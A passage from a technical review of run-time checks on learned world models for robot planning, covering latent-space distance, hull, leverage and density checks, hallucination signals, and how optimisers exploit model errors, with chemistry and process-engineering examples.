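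The filter also raised timeouts for other policies. For one trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, it cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised timeouts from 4% to 28%. Another policy, trained from recordings with a MOPO-style penalty based on the same disagreement score, failed in 63% of runs. Adding the filter reduced this to 26%, with timeouts in 33%. The penalty during training therefore did not remove the need for a check at run time.

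On the real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures only, and in 8% with UNISafe. They also tested the arm on scenes that looked very different from the training data. In those scenes, the fallback's own action exceeded the threshold and the robot stopped. It carried on when only the colour of the target block had changed. They gave no error rates for these demonstrations.

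Seo and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. It assumes that the robot starts in a safe state covered by the data and that nothing external disturbs it. The ensemble may agree on a wrong prediction even for a transition within the data. The calibration guarantee covers only familiar transitions, so it limits false refusals but not false acceptances. $V$ and the fallback are also learned approximations, so even a perfect threshold wouldn't guarantee safety, and the blocks still fell in one in five block-plucking runs.

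### Comparing prediction and observation after acting

All the checks so far estimate whether a prediction is likely to be good. Once the robot has acted, it can measure the error directly, as the distance between the state it predicted and the one it now observes:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \lVert E(o_{t+1}) - P(s_t, a_t) \rVert.$$

The difference between what the world model predicts and what is then observed corresponds to the residual in a Williams plot. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) describes a method that monitors this difference continuously and triggers a response, such as an emergency stop, when it exceeds a threshold. In simulation, the method detected changes in a robot's shape and in the strength of gravity. On a real quadcopter, it detected unexpected forces.

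Comparisons with the training data would miss many such changes. If somebody hangs a weight on the quadcopter, its position, speed and commands may all be ordinary, and only its response differs. UNISafe assumes that such disturbances don't occur, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) tested such an alarm with DINO-WM on two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube. The alarm detected all 113 introduced changes, 104 of them after the first block of actions, and never went off in held-out normal runs. Using the measured error to help correct the planner raised the success rate on 30 of the changes in the pushing task from 54% to 72%, compared with 78% when nothing had changed.

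But the alarm can only go off after the robot observes an outcome, so the robot must first carry out at least one action, or here a block of actions. That is acceptable if the robot can undo the action or if the first error is small, but the alarm comes too late for a yank that topples the tower. A doomed state is worse, because by the time the camera shows anything unusual, the sweets may be certain to spill even if the robot makes an emergency stop.

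The measured error also applies only to the action taken. A hundred accurate predictions of slow pulls are little evidence that the model can predict a yank. The check is more useful if the robot first tries a small, reversible part of the action, such as pulling the block by a millimetre, and compares the result with the prediction. This works for a tight block, which resists from the start, but not for a block that slides freely until the tower loses its support.

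## Why the checks fail in learned latent spaces

Distance, density and leverage checks work best on a handful of chosen descriptors, but a latent state has far more coordinates. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a world model that turns each video frame into 4,096 numbers. With that many coordinates, some checks become less effective for purely geometric reasons. Others fail because the encoder gives unfamiliar scenes codes similar to those of familiar scenes.

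### Distances bunch together

Suppose every latent coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. In each coordinate, the difference between two points has variance 2, so over $d$ coordinates the expected squared distance is $2d$ and the typical distance is about $\sqrt{2d}$. The standard deviation of the distance stays close to 1 however large $d$ is. Relative to the average distance, the spread is therefore

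$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}},$$

or about 32% for five coordinates and 1% for 4,096.

| | $d = 5$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two points | 3.0 | 90.5 |
| Standard deviation of that distance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Typical distance to the nearest of a million training points | 0.2 | 86 |
| Rise in the average distance if one coordinate shifts by 3 standard deviations | 1.2 | 0.05 |

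A nearest-neighbour check relies on familiar points having close neighbours, but in 4,096 dimensions the nearest of a million points is only about 5% closer than a random one. For a planner, it matters more that the distance barely responds to a large change in one coordinate. If one coordinate records how far a block sticks out of the tower, a shift of three standard deviations is a drastic change, but it raises the distance by only a twentieth of the distance's ordinary variation.

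By contrast, small changes in many coordinates are easy to detect. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in all 4,096 coordinates raises the average distance by 2. A new lamp in the room might change the latent state in this way, so a distance check could refuse because of the lamp but accept the misplaced block.

World-model errors often concentrate in a small part of the latent state. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) studied DINO-WM, which divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The most suspicious fifth of the patches accounted for about a third of the error after one predicted step, and for over 80% deep into a rollout. A single distance over all 75,264 numbers dilutes such an error, so it makes sense to score each patch separately.

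The calculation assumes that the coordinates vary independently, and real latent coordinates do not. If the data vary in only $k$ independent directions (the intrinsic dimension), the relative spread is about $1/\sqrt{2k}$, whatever the length of the vector. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, estimated $k$ for image classifiers with 128 units in the last hidden layer. An autoencoder compressed the 128 activations and reconstructed them for the classifier to use. The classifier kept its accuracy when the compressed version had only four or eight numbers. With $k = 8$ the relative spread is 25%, not much smaller than in the chemists' five-descriptor models.

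In the same classifiers, images closer to the training data were more likely to get the right label, even when Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance in all 128 dimensions. So distances in a learned space can be informative. But a world model's latent space probably has a higher intrinsic dimension than a classifier's, because it has to keep the position of every object that an action might move, rather than only what separates ten classes.

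### New points fall outside the convex hull

When the dimension $d$ is high, almost nothing passes a convex hull check. Suppose the $n$ training points lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. For each training point $x_i$, the ball whose diameter is the line segment from the origin to $x_i$ has radius at most ½, so its volume is at most $1/2^d$ of the large ball's.

These $n$ small balls cover the whole hull. A point $y$ lies outside the small ball of $x_i$ exactly when $y \cdot x_i < y \cdot y$. If $y$ were outside all of them, every weighted average of the products $y \cdot x_i$ would also be less than $y \cdot y$. But a point in the hull is itself a weighted average of training points, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, which makes one of these averages equal to $y \cdot y$. Therefore

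$$\frac{\text{volume of the hull}}{\text{volume of the ball}} \le \frac{n}{2^d}.$$

Hansen and Wang trained their model on about 20 million frames. If frames were uniform draws from a ball, the chance of a new one falling inside their convex hull would be at most 2% in 30 dimensions and about one in a trillion in 64 dimensions.

The checks fail because most of the volume in a high-dimensional space lies near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains 23% of its volume in five dimensions and 96% in 64 dimensions. Most new points therefore land in this outer layer, which the convex hull of a finite sample barely covers.

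Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured the effect on real images. They took a network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 latent coordinates at random, and counted the ordinary test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | Training images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
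|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photos (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Photos (ImageNet) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding coordinates can never bring an outside point into the hull, so the shares of points inside the hull would be no higher with all 512. A planner that used a hull check on such a latent space would refuse nearly every time, even in a scene just like its training data.

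Balestriero and colleagues also state that new points from a ball start to fall inside the hull once there are about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. That number is far too low, because even with $2^{d/2}$ training points, the bound above limits the probability to $1/2^{d/2}$. A different threshold lies at roughly $2^{d/2}$ points, below which the training points are most likely all corners of their own hull.

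In his reply, Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the geometry but argues that the hull should be computed in the compressed space. If two training points sit at the ends of a curved thread in the original space, the points along the thread between them lie off the straight line joining the ends, and so outside the hull. After the autoencoder straightens the thread, they lie inside it. Almost all test images were in the hull in his compressed spaces of up to eight dimensions, and about half were in 16 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

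The 16-dimensional case is the most useful for a refusal rule because it allows the hull check to be compared with a distance check. Whether an image lay inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the classifier was right about it. The distance to the nearest training image predicted this much better. Compression can therefore stop the hull check from refusing everything, but the check still predicts the classifier's errors poorly.

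### Leverage saturates

The leverage of a training case is the weight of its own measurement in its fitted value. If a regression has at least as many coefficients as training cases, and the cases are linearly independent, it can fit every measurement exactly. Each fitted value then depends only on its own measurement, so every training case has a leverage of 1, and leverage can't be used to identify unusual training cases.

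The formula cannot be applied to a new case, because $X^{\top}X$ has no inverse. Software often substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction absent from the training data. A new latent state could lie far out in such a direction and have a leverage of 0. Adding a small term $\lambda I$ to $X^{\top}X$ before inverting, as the Bayesian last layer does, avoids this. A state $x$ in an unseen direction then has a leverage of $\lVert x \rVert^2/\lambda$, so the check depends on the engineer's choice of $\lambda$.

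Trouble starts well before $p$ reaches $n$. The training leverages average $p/n$, but for fresh cases from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and a model without an intercept, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{new}}] = \frac{p}{n - p - 1}.$$

With 4,096 features the two averages compare as follows:

| Training cases $n$ | Average training leverage | Warning value $3p/n$ | Average leverage of fresh, familiar cases |
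|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 2.73 | 10.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 2.46 | 4.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.043 |

If $n$ is less than about $1.5p$, the average leverage of familiar cases exceeds the warning value. An engineer who looked only at the training data would miss this, because a training leverage never exceeds 1 and the warning value is above 1 whenever $n$ is below $3p$.

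This still matters with twenty million frames, because consecutive video frames are nearly the same picture. Repeating every distinct frame $r$ times divides every leverage by $r$, just as $r$ independent measurements of each would, but the copies add no information. If the copies share the same noise, the true variance of a prediction is $r$ times what the leverage formula gives.

Hansen and Wang have 260 recordings of each training task, and the shortest recordings last 25 frames. A separate check for one of the tasks with the shortest recordings would have 6,500 frames for 4,096 coordinates. That might be just enough if the frames were all distinct, since the average fresh leverage would be 1.70, below the warning value of 1.89. But if the frames came in groups of five nearly identical ones, only 1,300 would be distinct, far fewer than the coordinates. A cautious engineer would count recordings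 as well as frames, or compress the latent state first.

### Density models can prefer foreign inputs

A density check assumes that inputs with low density are unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a neural network that computes an exact probability density for an image. They trained Glow on one collection of images and used it to score images from another. The scores are in bits per pixel value, and a lower score means a higher density.

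| Training images | Score of familiar test images | Score of foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.07 bits for each adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model gave a typical house-number image a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical image of the kind it was trained on. A refusal rule based on density would have accepted the house numbers ahead of the familiar images. Two other types of density model also gave the house numbers higher densities. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to images of animals and vehicles.

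A standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions shows how this can happen. Its log density falls with the squared distance from the centre, as $-\lVert x \rVert^2/2$. But *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) explains that most of its points lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, so there are practically none near the centre, where the density is highest. Halving every coordinate of a typical point multiplies its density by $e^{3d/8}$. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues similarly traced the density gap between the two image collections to the collections' means and variances and the curvature of the model.

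Distance checks share this weakness. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the centre is about 64 from every training point, while the training points are about 90 from each other. If the encoder maps a blank camera image to the centre, a nearest-neighbour check will rate it as better supported than any real frame.

One remedy is to refuse inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. That would catch the blank image. Le Lan and Dinh show, however, that any rule based on density depends on the coordinates, even if the density model is perfect. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the data, the density changes to

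$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|}.$$

Suppose a robot's recorded pulling forces $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so that weak pulls are rare. A pull of 0.1 has density 0.2 and a pull of 0.9 has density 1.8. If the engineer records $x^2$ instead, both pulls have density 1. If the engineer records $x^4$, the order reverses, with density 50 for the weak pull and 0.62 for the strong one, even though the pulls are the same. Le Lan and Dinh construct such a change of coordinates for any desired density ranking.

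The coordinates of a latent space depend on the network's design and its random initial weights. A state could therefore be rare in one encoder's latent space and common in another's, even if both encoders preserve exactly the same information.

The density paradox also occurs in chemistry. Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, trained a density model on about 10,500 structures of a protein with a small molecule attached, leaving out seven protein families. The model rated one of these families, the α-carbonic anhydrases, as more typical than the training data. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of that family's attached molecules, which have fewer atoms. On the other eight test sets, which included a validation set and a standard benchmark, density predicted the errors of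 a separate binding-strength model well, with a correlation of −0.88 between a set's median log density and its average error.

They also tried distance and density checks in the latent space of the binding model. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best of five checks scored between 0.55 and 0.93, depending on the test set. The researchers picked the best check separately for each set, so anyone choosing one in advance would do worse.

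### The encoder hides what is unfamiliar

All the checks so far assume that an unfamiliar scene has an unfamiliar latent state. But an encoder $E$ can give two different scenes $o$ and $o'$ the same code, as happened with the learned features of the GRACE force models. Every score $D$ is then the same for both scenes, $D(E(o)) = D(E(o'))$. Some shared codes are unavoidable. The encoder has to fit the 150,528 colour values of each frame in Hansen and Wang's data into 4,096 numbers, so it has to discard most of the possible differences between frames.

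One example is a maze that the model has never encountered. The encoder and decoder reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places, but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data. A planner would look for a path through the wrong maze, and every state on that path would resemble the training data.

In their measurements, decoded frames differed from the originals by roughly 1% of the brightness range on tasks from the training set and by about 14% on ten new tasks. The researchers then collected 50 recordings of each new task with random actions. Retraining only the predictor on these recordings barely helped, because it was still working from a wrong description of the scene. The rollouts remained 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When the researchers retrained the encoder and decoder too, the rollouts became 2.7 decibels better than repeating the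 last frame.

Similarly, the predictor can output a familiar state after an unfamiliar action during a rollout, as in the car test by Seo and colleagues.

### Hansen and Wang's three signals

Hansen and Wang built a data set to find out where a world model goes wrong. It contains 65,600 recordings of 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. It totals 427 hours of video, with the action and reward at every step. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and kept ten for testing. The model's predictor starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into the next latent state.

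They use the word hallucination for an output that looks plausible but does not match reality, and distinguish three kinds:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already get the scene wrong before any prediction, as with the maze.
- In an action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. The model then works like a video generator, and a planner cannot use it to compare actions.
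- In a scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout contains an impossible event. In the game Pong, for instance, the ball jumped back into play after a point.

To detect them, they compute three signals from the model itself, without labels or further training. The round-trip residual decodes a predicted latent state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes the image again and measures the difference:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - E(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert.$$

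Flow instability, $u_f$, measures how much the prediction still changes during the later refinement steps. Inter-seed variance, $u_s$, measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise with the same past and action. All three measures also rise when a lot is moving, so the researchers divide them by $m$, the usual change in the latent state from one frame to the next.

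They compared the signals with actual errors on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. The error measure was the accuracy of the rollout relative to repeating the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with it, so high values went with poor rollouts. They also tested whether the signals could pick out cases in which the model ignored the action, or in which the rollout was no better than repeating the last frame. The table shows AUROC:

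| Score | Action ignored | Rollout diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance, divided by motion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

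The nearest-neighbour check did clearly better than chance, so distance still has some use in a real latent space despite the geometric problems. But it did much worse than the model's own signals, especially on diverging rollouts.

But motion alone did almost as well as the signals in the right-hand column, probably because of how divergence is defined. In a scene where little moves, repeating the last frame is nearly perfect, so even a decent rollout can fail to beat it. Dividing a signal by motion raises it in those same scenes. Part of the correlation of −0.8 may have the same cause. The left-hand column, where the signals beat motion by 0.07 to 0.09, is better evidence that they detect faults in the model. The scores are also aggregated by task, so the table is less informative about whether a signal can separate a good plan from a bad one within a task.

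Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. The number of frames for a task predicted almost nothing, so the states and actions those frames cover matter more. Further training that sampled all tasks equally often, instead of all frames, improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on average. They also had a planner seek out situations with a high round-trip residual and recorded 50 such runs of each new task. Training on these recordings raised planning performance on the new tasks from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for recordings by experts or people and 0.23 for recordings of random actions. Each figure rests on three episodes per task, so the small differences are uncertain.

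They did not use the signals to refuse plans. They tested only simulated tasks and left open whether the results carry over to much larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

### Wrong outcomes that look right

Alrasheed and colleagues describe an error in *MEND* that no check on states alone can catch. Let $R(z_t)$ be the set of states that the robot could reach from $z_t$ in one step with any action, and $R(z_t, a_t)$ the part that it could reach with the action it actually takes. A prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$ can then be wrong in two ways:

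$$\underbrace{\hat z_{t+1} \notin R(z_t)}_{\text{unreachable state}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\hat z_{t+1} \in R(z_t) \setminus R(z_t, a_t)}_{\text{incorrect action outcome}}.$$

A state in which one block passes through another is unreachable. If the model predicts that a sideways yank leaves the tower standing with the block halfway out, the prediction is wrong for that action, but the predicted state is familiar, and a slow pull could have produced it.

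The detector is a network trained on real transitions. During training, noise is added to the true next state, and the network learns to remove it using the current state. Given a prediction by the world model, the network estimates how far and in which direction the prediction would have to move to become a plausible next state. That distance is the suspicion score.

They tested the detector on two simulated navigation tasks with a DINO-WM model, counting the half of the predictions with the larger errors as hallucinated. Its AUROC was 0.80 on a task with a wall and 0.69 in a maze. A simple density check, which fitted one normal distribution to the valid states, scored 0.65 and 0.63. In the maze, the detector would still rate a hallucinated prediction as less suspect than a good one almost a third of the time.

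The researchers also built a check for incorrect predictions of an action's outcome. A second network inferred the action from the current state and the predicted one, and the check flagged any mismatch with the real action as suspicious. It scored 0.49, no better than chance. They explain that the world model receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually agree with the action. For the yank, the model might correctly predict that the block moves sideways at the right speed but wrongly predict that the tower stays upright. The second network would still infer the correct action, so the check would miss the error.

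Using the detector to repair predictions reduced their error by only 6% and 3%. A correction can move a state back towards the set of plausible states, but it cannot identify the true state among them.

### Remedies and their record

An encoder that preserves distances would address the collapse directly. Suppose each layer adds a correction $g$ to its input, $y = x + g(x)$, and $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$. Then

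$$(1-c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert y - y' \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

so different inputs stay different. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by scaling down each layer's weights according to the most that they can stretch any vector. The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the network may shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58-fold. It also can't hold for all images once the encoder compresses them, because 4,096 numbers cannot keep every pair of 150,528-number images apart.

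Even a perfect distance-preserving encoder would preserve pixel distances between images. A new lamp changes many pixels, so it would shift the encoding more than a block that has slipped by a millimetre. The evidence for spectral normalisation comes mostly from image and text classification. Neither Hansen and Wang nor Alrasheed and colleagues tried it, so its value for planners with world models remains largely conjecture.

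Checking the state and the action together has better support, since it caught most of the unsafe states that the state-only density check missed in the car test. But in the *MEND* experiments, adding the action barely changed the detector's AUROC, which was 0.799 with the action and 0.801 without it. These results are compatible because the combination of state and action in the car test was itself unfamiliar, which a check on the inputs can detect. The inputs give such a check much less evidence of an error when they are ordinary and the model predicts the wrong outcome.

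The action also needs to be measured on its own scale. If seven action numbers are appended to 4,096 latent ones and a single distance is computed, an action that is five standard deviations out in one coordinate raises the typical distance only from 90.6 to 90.7, so the check would miss even a violent action. Separate thresholds for state and action avoid this, but they miss an ordinary action in an ordinary state if the combination is new. It is better to compare the action with those recorded in similar states.

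Decoding and re-encoding has the most direct evidence in a large world model. Besides the results in the table, the residual in Hansen and Wang's original model averaged 3.9 on the ten new tasks and 1.3 on ten tasks from the training set, so it responded strongly to unfamiliar environments. However, the check would miss a perfect collapse, in which a new maze gets exactly the same code as an old one. The decoder would draw the old maze, the encoder would return the same code, and the residual would be zero. For the current observation, comparing the decoded image with the camera image would expose the wrong walls, but the robot has no camera image for the later steps of a plan.

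An incorrect action outcome would also pass the check, because a realistic image of it survives the round trip. Graber and colleagues mention another known weakness of reconstruction checks, that a powerful decoder may reconstruct simple foreign inputs well.

The remaining option is to run the check in coordinates that matter for the task, such as the positions of the gripper and the block. This reduces the number of dimensions to the range where the chemists' checks work. It also supplies the prior knowledge that Le Lan and Dinh argue a density check needs. For four of their tasks, Hansen and Wang mapped how often the recordings visited each position of the main object, and mapped the round-trip residual alongside. The residual was highest where visits were rare, particularly around the edge of the visited area. This suggests that a density check on position alone would find many of the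 positions where the residual is high, but the maps provide only a visual comparison, not a detection rate.

In a simulator, the true positions are available at every step, but a real robot has to estimate them from camera images, often with another neural network that may also fail in an unfamiliar scene. Somebody also has to decide which coordinates to include in the check. A check on the positions of the gripper and block would accept a familiar pull on a familiar-looking tower even if the blocks were wet.

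## What happens when the planner searches for plans that pass the check

Engineers usually test a domain check on recorded or random cases, but a planner selects the passing plan with the best predicted score for the robot to carry out. The robot can therefore often carry out badly overrated plans even when few of the plans that pass are badly overrated.

### A low error rate and a large search

Suppose 10% of candidate plans are badly overrated and the check catches 99% of those. Each candidate then has a 0.1% chance of being overrated and passing anyway. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one such plan turns up among $N$ candidates is

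$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N,$$

which is 63% for 1,000 candidates. The planner will probably choose that plan, because its score is too high. A robot that picked plans at random would act on an overrated plan that had passed the check about once in 1,000 decisions, but with the search it does so in more than half of them. With 9,000 candidates, as in the search by Tian and colleagues, the chance is 99.99%. To bring it down to 1%, the check could miss only about one in 90,000 of the overrated plans.

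Real candidates are not independent. If the 1,000 plans were 50 groups of near-copies that shared the same errors, the chance of including an overrated plan that passes would be only 5%. But the cross-entropy method draws each new round from around the best plans of the last one, so if it finds one overrated plan early, it can fill the later rounds with near-copies of that plan. A robot also replans after every action. A search over 30 candidates has a 3% chance of including an overrated plan that passes, but over 100 such searches the chance rises to 95%.

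### Small errors, large errors and gradients

The harm depends on how large the errors are. Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first case, every prediction has an independent normal error of the same size. In the second, the predictions are exact except for 0.1% of candidates, which pass the check with a predicted value of 10 and a true value of −10. The table shows averages for the plan with the best predicted value.

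| Candidates | Best true value available | Small errors: predicted value | Small errors: true value | Rare large errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −5.1 |
| 9,000 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −10.0 |

A longer search still finds better plans when the world model makes small errors everywhere, although half of the chosen plan's predicted value is error. If the errors are large but rare, searching about 30 candidates works best and a long search is disastrous. Domain checks are mainly meant to remove these large errors, which also do the most harm when a check misses a few of them.

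Some planners follow the gradient instead of sampling, changing the plan in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. A plan of 25 steps with seven commands each contains 175 numbers. Suppose a small change in any one of them alters the model's error by the same amount. If the planner changes all 175 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the error changes by about $\sqrt{175} \approx 13$ times that amount. If it makes every change in the direction that raises the score, the error can grow by 175 times that amount. A gradient search can therefore move toward an overrated plan instead of finding one by chance, so the 0.1% rate is of little use for predicting how soon it will reach one.

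A solver that finds the global optimum is the extreme case. It will return an overrated plan if that plan passes the check and has the best score, however rare such plans are.

### Molecule generators that optimise a QSAR

Chemists ran into this problem when they began using QSARs to design molecules. A molecule generator proposes structures, scores them with a QSAR, shifts towards the highest-scoring ones and repeats, much like the cross-entropy method.

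Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether molecules generated to score highly on one model also scored highly on similar models. They used three sets of 667 to 842 molecules, each set measured for activity against one protein, and split each set at random into two parts. They used the first part to train the model whose score the generator would maximise, along with a control model that differed only in its random seed. They trained a second control model on the other part. All three were random forests of roughly equal accuracy, and the score was the share of trees that classed a molecule as active. With three different generators, the optimised score kept rising while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting peculiarities of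 the optimised model and its training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. They set aside a tenth of each data set, added close variants of those molecules, and scored them all with the three models. The gap between the models' scores appeared even though no generator was involved. It grew with the score, and for the highest-scoring molecules the models trained on different parts disagreed by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, molecules that the first model scored between 0.5 and 0.6 scored less than 0.2 with the model trained on the other part.

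They then built two tasks in which the models agreed from the start. In one, they put similar molecules into both parts. In the other, they used more trees and required at least three molecules in each leaf, which makes a forest less sensitive to individual data points. They also started the generators from molecules like those in the training data. The gap then largely disappeared.

The two explanations overlap, because picking the highest-scoring molecules from a held-out set is itself a selection, and one would expect those molecules to be overrated on average. This can happen even if the generator produces no exotic structures. A model can be accurate on average on held-out data and still make large errors on its best-scoring cases, so an engineer should plot the error against the predicted score before letting a planner maximise that score. Comparing the model with a control model trained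 on the same data is a weak substitute for this plot, because the disagreement between the two models did not grow with the score.

None of these comparisons shows how active the generated molecules are, because the control scores also come from models. Langevin and colleagues found that many molecules were useless to a chemist even when all three models' predictions agreed.

### Domain limits inside the generator

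An obvious remedy is to make the generator stay inside an applicability domain. Langevin, Grebner and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Applicability Domains to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set a molecule's predicted activity to 0 if it was outside the domain and left it unchanged otherwise. They compared 16 definitions of the domain. Some required a similarity above 0.5 to at least one reference molecule. Others were bounding boxes on physical and chemical properties such as weight, on the presence of structural fragments, or on how often each fragment occurs. Several combined two of these.

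Their main generator was a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text. On 667 molecules tested against the protein JAK2, most of the definitions failed to keep the generated molecules' basic properties, such as molecular weight and ring size, within the range of the data. Under one similarity rule, the generated molecules weighed close to 1,000 daltons on average, compared with 500 in the data. A molecule with a similarity just above 0.5 can still contain a large unfamiliar part. The three definitions that worked best combined a box on properties with a box on fragments.

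The bounding box's success here is surprising because it is among the crudest checks for ordinary QSAR queries. It probably works partly because a box on many fragments sets a separate limit for each, so a molecule that breaks one limit fails even if it meets all the others. A similarity score combines everything into one number, which a generator can keep high in many different ways.

How strict the check had to be also depended on the optimiser. Two genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine molecules, stayed within the normal range of properties under many more of the definitions than the neural network did, but they reached far lower predicted activity. A domain check that looks adequate with a weak search may therefore fail with a stronger search.

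In another dataset, which contained two distinct families of molecules, the best definition worked for each family alone but gave poor molecules when the families were combined. This was probably because the combined domain was much broader and included the gap between the two families.

These results concern whether the molecules looked like plausible drugs, not whether the QSAR predicted their activity correctly. Langevin and colleagues even defined the domain using molecules that the QSAR had not been trained on. The experiments show how an optimiser can satisfy a loose limit with implausible molecules, but not how much a tight limit improves the QSAR's predictions.

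### Optimisers confined to the data in process engineering

Process engineers have measured prediction errors at the points an optimiser chooses. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, trained small neural networks on eight artificial data sets with two inputs and then searched for each network's lowest predicted value with a global solver. They confined the solver either to the convex hull of the data or to the region accepted by a one-class support vector machine. This classifier learns the outline of the data from examples of one kind only. It accepts a point $x$ if

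$$\sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2\right) \ge \rho,$$

which resembles a kernel density check, except that only training points on or outside the outline get a positive weight $\alpha_i$. The table shows the network's error at the point the solver chose.

| Shape of the data | Error, convex hull | Error, one-class classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
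| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the banana, the hull included the empty space inside the curve. The solver chose a point there with a predicted value of −5.2 and a true value of about +3.3. The first box had no gap, but a few noisy points stretched its hull into a region with little data. In three of the eight cases, the choice of check made almost no difference to the error. For the second box, the classifier led to a worse result because it excluded a point where the network was accurate and the true value was about 0.4 better.

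Schweidtmann and colleagues also applied the method to data with 20 inputs from an Italian sulfur recovery plant. They had no physical model of the plant and did not test the chosen setting, so this example provides no evidence about accuracy.

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) studied a larger problem in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*. A solver had to find the cheapest food aid basket that met nutritional needs and had a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models learned to predict palatability from 121,589 simulated baskets of 25 foods. Because a known formula generated the scores, the researchers could calculate the true palatability of every basket the solver chose. The errors below are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors.

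| Model | Ordinary validation data | Solver's choice, no limit | Solver's choice inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

An error of 0.5 is the difference between a basket that just meets the standard and an inedible one. The hull removed most of the added error, but the boosted trees' error was still nearly twice their validation error, and the single decision tree's was twice its own.

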